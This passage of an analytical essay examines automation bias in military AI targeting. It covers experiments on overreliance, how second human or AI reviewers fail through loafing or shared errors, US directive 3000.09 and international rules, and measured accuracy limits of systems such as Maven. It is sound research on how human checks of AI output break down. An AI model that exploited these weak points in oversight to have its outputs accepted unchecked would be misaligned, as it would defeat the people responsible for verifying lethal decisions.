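Screening differs from the other cases because nobody knows in advance which bag needs the extra look. Five more seconds on each of 10,000 bags adds about 14 hours of work, so a screener who works quickly is not being careless. An analyst who has to verify every sentence an AI writes faces the same limit. But police need to check an alibi only for the few people they intend to arrest, and the military needs to reread the source only for the few ships it intends to board. In those cases, the check takes almost no effort compared with the action it might prevent.

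Checking also takes more work later in the chain. The analyst who questioned the chatbot already had access to the reporting on the manifest. A commander would first have had to find out that a chatbot was involved, then trace what it had used, with aircraft already in the air. Later readers have more at stake and less information, and they tend to assume that someone earlier has checked, as the pilots and controllers did over Iraq in 1994. The judge who signed the warrant for Randal Reid could have asked who the "credible source" was, but had no reason to suspect that it was software.

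## What reduces overreliance, and what do the rules require?

The detective in Michael Oliver's case needed only to compare Oliver's arms with a video. Researchers have tried several ways to get people to make such checks. Some have worked, but usually against one kind of error, and they often led people to reject more good advice. The rules that govern military decisions require few of these methods.

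### Practice with failures

Warning people that a machine can fail reduces overreliance much less than letting them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

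In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent missed it too, compared with 18 per cent (two of 11) of those who had seen failures in training. The groups were very small, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well. The first group had learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training, so air-defence crews should first experience an aid's failure in a simulator.

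The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, a failure neither group had experienced before, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. So crews probably need practice with each kind of failure. For example, targeting staff who have learned to catch misread images may still assume that the software will flag an old record.

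Two years later Manzey co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. His own experiment is consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since practice greatly reduced one kind of error but did not change the other. The students also took the test on the day they trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would stay wary through months of uneventful watches.

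Practice with a system's failures can also lead people to underestimate it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants. In one experiment, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but they underestimated what it could do. Dietvorst's participants reacted similarly to a model's mistakes.

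### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the right ingredient for three meals in four. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a note of its uncertainty. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

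When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion straight away followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. This was a small to medium effect (0.36 standard deviations). These requirements raised the share who found the right ingredient despite the wrong advice from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the requirements recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

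Requiring a delay or a first decision did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with the requirement and 56 per cent without. Since people did much better when the advice was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that they picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with good advice, down from 72. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that such measures reduce reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. The two effects cancel out when people are choosing food, but the trade-off may be well worth accepting when they are approving a strike, because killing the wrong people is usually worse than missing a target.

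The three methods worked about equally well, so deciding first had no clear advantage over a simple delay. The benefit may have depended on personality. Only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly on the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. However, they and those who don't enjoy it improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

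Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three methods of this kind failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. Other studies in Romeo and Conti's review are more favourable. People who judged a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. Among radiologists and cardiologists, however, seeing the AI's answer first improved diagnoses overall, although it also made wrong answers more influential. Doctors who decided first tended either to stick to their own answer or, if the AI agreed with them, to trust it too much afterwards.

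In another of the reviewed experiments, 40 people had to make an initial decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. They relied on the AI more when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted themselves more when they had longer to study the task at the start. A reviewer who decides first also needs a source of information independent of the software, or she may make the same error.

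### Holding people accountable

Armed forces already have ranks, signatures and courts martial to hold people accountable, but the evidence that accountability reduces overreliance is uneven. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that participants held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than others. Mosier's pilots did not respond to being held accountable, although those who already felt accountable checked more. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy, but they searched only for studies from 2015 onward, which excluded the 2000 experiment.

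In one study, 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose between job candidates. Emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked. Telling them about errors the system could make led them to check more, and people who checked more thoroughly made better choices. This suggests that reviewers need to know which errors to look for, as well as who is responsible for mistakes.

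### Confidence scores and explanations

Researchers have found little evidence that showing a machine's confidence helps people decide when to doubt it, though it should help if the displayed confidence tracks the machine's accuracy. In *To Trust or to Think*, a note of the AI's uncertainty did no better than an explanation. In an experiment with 160 students who managed simulated missions of uncrewed vehicles, feedback on whether their trust matched the system's reliability did not help them catch its wrong recommendations. The West Point cadets did respond to a label about testing, but the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

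Explanations can reduce aversion by persuading sceptics to accept good advice, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. In a study of 92 radiologists reading mammograms, coloured maps that highlighted suspicious areas improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Romeo and Conti found that very technical explanations can mislead people by overloading them, while very simple ones can mislead by leaving out the information people need to spot an error.

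People can be willing to reject an AI's advice and still be poor at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They rejected 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice. Richer displays did not help them tell the two apart.

Explanations help in some conditions. In five maze-solving experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem, according to *AI Watchdog*. In another experiment, radiologists diagnosed more accurately when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer. Experts may spot a false step that a layperson would miss.

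The most useful explanation for a proposed target may therefore be short and easy to check, such as the date of the newest photograph and the name of the original source. A fluent paragraph on why the building is probably a headquarters would take longer to check, yet might be more convincing.

### A second reviewer

Social loafing can undo the benefit of a second reviewer, and it can happen with machines as well as colleagues. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working after it found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Those who followed the robot appeared to search the boards just as thoroughly, so the researchers think they paid less attention to what they were looking at. Logging which images reviewers open would not detect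 this.

Such loafing can be reduced. In laboratory monitoring tasks, people checked an automated system less when they believed a crewmate was also watching it, but the drop was smaller when they expected feedback on their own performance. This feedback is a more specific form of accountability than a signature on an approval form.

The order of work can also keep reviewers independent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers tested this on more than 41,000 decisions that people had already made, drawn from ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by an average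 of 4.45 percentage points.

Most of the gain came from accepting more good advice. When people in the ordinary arrangement disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time, whereas the tiebreaker sided with it 71 per cent of the time. But a second person often gets the same cases wrong as an AI does. When the AI was wrong, people in the ordinary arrangement kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time.

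As a result, the new method was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so the new method was more accurate overall. By a rough calculation, that advantage would disappear if errors made when the AI was wrong did about three times as much harm as errors made when it was right, and for strikes the ratio might well be higher. A commander could instead treat any disagreement as a reason to hold fire, but would then miss more targets.

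The method also needs extra people. Between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a tiebreaker, depending on the task, so a list of 1,000 targets might need several hundred more reviews. Berger and colleagues combined answers from people who had worked separately, so their study cannot show whether people in the same command post would answer as independently.

### A second AI

Using a second AI to check the first costs much less than using a second officer, and boredom does not affect its checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They worked through six medical cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that had been inserted deliberately. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy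 on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation.

The physicians with this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the trial was randomised and involved professionals and a current kind of AI. But it tested the two aids together, so the traffic light may not account for all of the improvement. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to detect than the errors a model makes by itself, since models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes.

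A green light also gives reviewers a new reason to check less carefully. Central Command's changes to Maven may have the same effect. A second AI that reads only the first AI's sources will find faulty reasoning more easily than false data.

### What the Pentagon's directive covers

US directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It is more specific about the equipment, calling for realistic testing, training, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It sets no minimum time for considering a target and does not specify what share of the machine's errors operators must be able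 to catch.

Patriot and Aegis come under the directive, but software that only recommends targets does not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers have neglected such software because a person still makes the decision, even though the software has already shaped that person's options. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) similarly argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the international debate has concentrated on the weapon at the end of the targeting process. In the strike on the school in Minab, for example, people approved the target and launched the missile, so the strike could have complied fully with a rule about human judgement over weapons.

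Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. Their proposals include naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI targeting, keeping readable logs, reviewing the software's legality, and having operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. Logs would make an inquiry much easier. The proposal for careful review is weaker. It does not specify how long a review should take or what the operator should compare the target with, so an officer with only 20 seconds could still sign a statement that she had been careful.

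Non-binding recommendations from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, come closer to requiring measured performance. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass examinations, units would recertify regularly and share performance figures with testers, and a designated officer would record both software flaws and user mistakes. Congress has ordered a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but a model's score would not measure how many of its errors a tired reviewer catches.

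Policy in 2026 has put more weight on speed. In a January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster, arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than using systems that do not yet behave exactly as intended. The 2023 directive remained in force, with an update pending in the summer. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions.

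### Declarations, drafts and the laws of war

Kahn and colleagues quote two international texts that mention automation bias by name. The first is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and a state could satisfy this clause with a lecture, which is roughly the training that Bahner's less successful group received.

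The second text is a May 2025 draft from the UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons. It would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias "as much as possible". Detecting the bias would require measuring it, so the draft goes further than the declaration, but it sets no standard for the measurement. Because the draft is about autonomous weapons, it may also leave out software like Maven. The 2024 US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons is vaguer still and calls only for humans to stay in control.

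The laws of war apply whatever technology an army uses, whether its targets come from a paper file, an old database or Maven. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

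The rule's weak point is the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A reviewer can feasibly check less in seven minutes than in an hour. The law is less clear on how far a commander can rely on a shortage of time that he created by ordering 1,000 strikes in a day. That defence seems weak for a building that has been on a target list for years, and much stronger for a missile launcher that is about to move.

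| Rule | Time to review | Information | Authority to refuse | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No minimum | Understandable controls and displays | Procedures for switching functions off | Tests of the weapon, but no required catch rate for people |
| Political Declaration, training clause | Not mentioned | Training on the system's limits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
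| UN draft of May 2025, automation-bias clause | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied by "detect", but with no standard |
| Protocol I, precautions in attack | Whatever is feasible | Enough to verify the target, as far as feasible | A duty to cancel or suspend if the target proves civilian | None |

Of these rules, the duty to cancel an attack comes closest to protecting a reviewer who objects. But it applies only once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and a reviewer who has doubts may need time and permission to find out whether it is.

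### The case for speed

Every extra check takes time, and in some engagements people die because of the delay. A ballistic missile may arrive before a second officer can look at the screen, or a launcher may move and fire again. Software can save staff as well as time. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000.

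Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly as following bad advice. When people in Berger and colleagues' data first disagreed with a right answer, they went on to accept it only 34 per cent of the time. An air-defence crew that behaved the same way would let through about two-thirds of the attackers that the machine had recognised and the crew had not. Neither of the international clauses on automation bias mentions the error of rejecting good advice. This may be because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, people tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action.

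These arguments justify fast automatic modes for missile defence, with the training and sensors to support them, but they are less persuasive for strikes on buildings. If software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from five hours to ten minutes, a commander can spend another half-hour on an independent check and still save more than four hours. The check causes a delay only if the commander has already committed the saved time to the next target.

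## Do human failings or technical limits matter more?

An armed force that wants fewer mistaken strikes can buy better software or prepare its reviewers better. Which it should do first depends partly on why strikes go wrong, and researchers disagree about that. Some mainly blame how people use AI, others stress the systems' technical limits, and a third group distrusts the term "human error".

### Rival explanations

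Schneider argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that the biggest danger of military AI is human. Armed forces choose their suppliers, their systems and the tasks those systems perform, so their choices decide what AI does in a war. People also overrate new technology, especially when they know little about the subject and have no good options. Schneider saw this in her own wargames, which gave players on the brink of nuclear war a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that the weapon's effects were uncertain, but they disregarded the uncertainty. Players who knew the least about nuclear strategy were the most willing to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's arsenal.

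Kahn, writing for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that even the most autonomous systems usually work in teams with people, and that the worst dangers come from friction between the two. She calls it a myth that the main risks lie in the technology.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give more weight to technical limits. AI tends to fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A model that has learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Military data are often scarce because enemies hide their most valuable weapons. The data are also often skewed because some enemies hide better than others or deceive on purpose. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Someone who has flipped a coin thousands of times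 can be nearly sure it is fair but still not know how it will land next, and an enemy's next move can be just as hard to predict.

These views depend on each other, because an officer's overconfidence in a machine does harm only where the machine has a limit. Schneider accepts that such limits will become dangerous in war, when enemies try to manipulate models, data and users. Probasco and colleagues point out that all five of their recommendations concern people, whom they regard as the last line of defence. A person can attribute a failure to the technology and still think that the remedy lies with its users.

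Sometimes the disagreement is only about whether to call a failure human or technical. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while reporting 90 per cent confidence. According to Air Force Times, Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" but did not blame the algorithm, because "we fed it the wrong training data". An engineer could reasonably call the failure a technical limit, since the system could not handle conditions outside its training.

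David Woods, Sidney Dekker and their co-authors argue in *Behind Human Error* (2010) that "human error" is a label people attach to an action once they know it turned out badly, and that the action usually made sense at the time, given what the person could see and what else demanded attention. They see the error as the place to start looking for a cause. In the *Vincennes* case, for instance, investigators could stop at the petty officer who misreported the airliner's altitude, or go on to ask why the system had no display showing whether an aircraft was climbing.

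This is good advice, but investigators could keep applying it indefinitely. The contractor's decision to leave out that display probably made sense at the time too, and so did the Navy's decision to accept the design. An inquiry can reasonably stop at something that somebody can still change. The argument also doesn't excuse everyone. The investigators of the *Gettysburg* shootdown thought the captain already had enough correct information to hold fire.

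### What would have prevented each accident?

An investigator can ask whether a better machine would have prevented the accident with the same people, and whether better-prepared people would have prevented it with the same machine, instead of sorting causes into human and technical. Either improvement must have been feasible at the time, because a perfect machine or an infallible officer would prevent almost any accident. Better preparation includes more time and staff as well as more training.

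For the two cases below that ended without an attack, the question is what would have prevented the false alarm or false report.

| Case | Better machine, same people | Better-prepared people, same machine |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Uncertain: a display of rising or falling altitude might have been enough | Uncertain: reading the altitude off the consoles might have been enough |
| Patriot, 2003 | Probably: fewer false missile tracks | Probably: practice with false alarms, and knowledge of the system's mode |
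| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Yes: satellites that could tell sunlight from a rocket | No: Petrov already doubted the alarm |
| Minab, 2026 | Uncertain: Maven might have flagged the old record | Uncertain: reviewers might have compared recent images |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Uncertain: nobody has published the chatbot's answer | Probably: the analyst could have checked the claim against its source |

Both *Vincennes* entries depend on whether the captain would have held fire if he had heard the right altitude, and his superiors disagreed about that. The Minab entries are uncertain for different reasons. Even with a warning from Maven, staff might have approved the site, since they had 1,000 targets to strike that day. According to Just Security, officers reportedly produced the coordinates without checking the old record against current imagery or intelligence. That suggests better-prepared staff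 could have caught the mistake if they had newer information to check.

Preparation also depends on staffing. Air Force Times reported in March that Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. However well trained, one person is less likely than ten to look at a given building.

Some remedies also fall outside both questions. If somebody had linked the analyst's 2019 note to the official target database, the same staff with the same version of Maven might not have targeted the school. An official cited by Egypt Independent said the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers. Closing Tehran's airspace in 2020 would have been another such remedy.

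### Why blame has no percentages

In the Patriot case, either change alone would probably have been enough. When an accident requires two failures, preventing either one prevents the accident, so it makes no sense to ask which caused more of it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, 50 were wrong and the officer missed 40 per cent of the errors, so 20 wrong strikes went ahead:

wrong strikes = proposals × share that are wrong × share of errors missed

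Either perfect software or a perfect reviewer would have prevented all 20 accidents. By that measure, the software and the reviewer were each 100 per cent responsible, which adds up to 200 per cent. Their contributions can't be separated, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, would divide the blame equally. But it would give the same 50:50 split for every accident that needed both failures, so it would not help explain any particular one.

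By this equation, halving the software's error rate would prevent ten of the 20 wrong strikes, and so would halving the share of errors that the officer misses. A commander should therefore start with whichever is cheaper to halve, which can differ between units that use the same software. If reviewers have never practised with the software's failures, a few days in a simulator might help most. If they already check carefully but rely on the same faulty database as the software, more training would achieve little.

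Responsibility for a strike is separate from its cause. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander, not a software engineer, will ultimately be responsible for a strike. A commander can be responsible even if better software would have prevented the strike.

Investigators could still take 100 accidents and count how many each kind of improvement would have prevented. They might find that better software would have prevented 70 and better preparation 60, which adds up to more than 100 because many accidents would appear in both counts. Those figures would help someone decide what to buy, but only if the 100 accidents were a fair sample.

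### What accident files leave out

Inquiry files would not be a fair sample of how people use machines. Suppose crews follow a classifier's label 1,000 times, it is right 980 times, and each of the 20 errors leads to an inquiry. The files will then contain 20 cases of people wrongly trusting a machine and none of people rightly trusting it. If the crews would have been right only 95 per cent of the time on their own, they would have made 50 errors without the machine, yet someone reading the files might conclude that they should have relied on their own judgement.

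The files also omit mistakes that nobody noticed or that the military did not accept as mistakes. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack a few hundred metres away, which the ground commander called in after Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

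If Barakat is right, this was a deadly mistake, although Maven did its own task correctly by detecting the vehicle. More accurate object recognition would not have shown the commander who was inside.

Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which is a fair challenge to people who promised it would. The headline's claim that deaths rose is weaker evidence against Maven, because more strikes or looser rules could also cause a rise. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version published by Airwars, notes that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Without that number, nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used Maven with those that didn't.

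Some of Maven's developers make the opposite claim on no better evidence. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes a team member's view that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike in 2021 would have lived if AI had reached military drones sooner. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson, "An algorithm would never have taken that shot." Both may be right that a better machine would have prevented these errors, but they were comparing some of the worst human mistakes with software that nobody ran. A fair comparison would also include cases that people got right and the software might have got wrong.

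### Measured limits of military AI

Few public figures show how well military AI works, and most are old and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that in December 2017, a week into combat trials, Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy. Manson's book gives a less favourable account. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, and more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

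Both figures could be correct if the objects were rare. If 100 of 1,000 images contain a vehicle, an algorithm that correctly classifies 80 per cent of the images with vehicles and 80 per cent of those without will find 80 vehicles and report another 180 that are not there. About 69 per cent of its detections will therefore be wrong.

The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times, which repeated the figures in March 2026, gives no rate for analysts in those conditions, which presumably make their work harder too. The figures are for algorithms from at least two years before the Iran war, and they don't show how well people and Maven did together. Even the unreliable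 early version once spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

Some technical limits have proved easy to reduce. When US forces began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, its algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and of more than 1,500 algorithms, only about two dozen proved fit for use in Ukraine. Manson says in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that staff gathered more satellite pictures and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. By May the Army unit involved was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it passed on 267. People had overcome much of the technical problem within about three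 months, at least for that war.

Newer evidence is patchy. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones the United States is developing for a possible war with China. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but developers delivered them late and had trouble fitting them to different drones. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. By contrast, the president of the American company Shield AI says that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. That figure comes from the software's seller, and it does not measure recognition, since a munition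 can accurately hit the wrong target, as the missiles at Minab apparently did.

None of these figures updates the 2024 comparison between Maven and analysts, and no single accuracy figure is enough to judge how dangerous a system is. An enemy can make the system less accurate by changing camouflage. The danger of a given error rate also depends on where commanders use the system. Manson reports that planners expect to tolerate more mistakes at sea, because once civilian ships have had time to leave an area, almost anything still there would be hostile. In a city, the same algorithm would be far more likely to pick out civilians.

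CSET describes a related problem for governments in a crisis. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about an enemy, but relying on it adds uncertainty about how likely the AI is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Better test figures would reduce that added uncertainty, though by less if the enemy has prepared something the tests did not include.

### What better models change

As the earlier target examples showed, a more accurate model can still lead to more uncaught errors if people check its output less carefully and commanders order more strikes.

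The growth in use is easier to document than the change in accuracy. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, says language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Manson thinks the ability to verify or cross-check those targets is quietly eroding.

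If US forces used all of that capacity, the share of proposals that ended in a wrong strike would have to fall by 80 per cent to keep the daily number of wrong strikes the same. If reviewers also relaxed and caught only 10 per cent of errors instead of 60 per cent, Maven's own error rate would have to fall by 91 per cent, for example from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Software can improve that much, but nobody has published figures showing that Maven did.

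One officer described agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer working at that pace has little chance of noticing an incorrect detection, although the speed alone does not prove complacency, because the detections may all have been correct.

Better software could also leave people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is even roughly right, software that collects the data could give analysts many times as long to judge what it means. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. But the evidence it cites is about speed and staffing, so it doesn't show whether analysts used the saved time to think more carefully or to approve more targets.

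The remaining errors are also likely to be of a different kind. More training pictures can teach an algorithm to recognise a tank without a turret, but they won't correct an outdated record or reveal a decision the enemy has not yet made. Reviewers often share these errors, so as models improve, a separate source of information will probably help reviewers more than further training in scepticism. A capable model could consult that source itself, as Central Command now wants Maven to do, if someone has connected the two.
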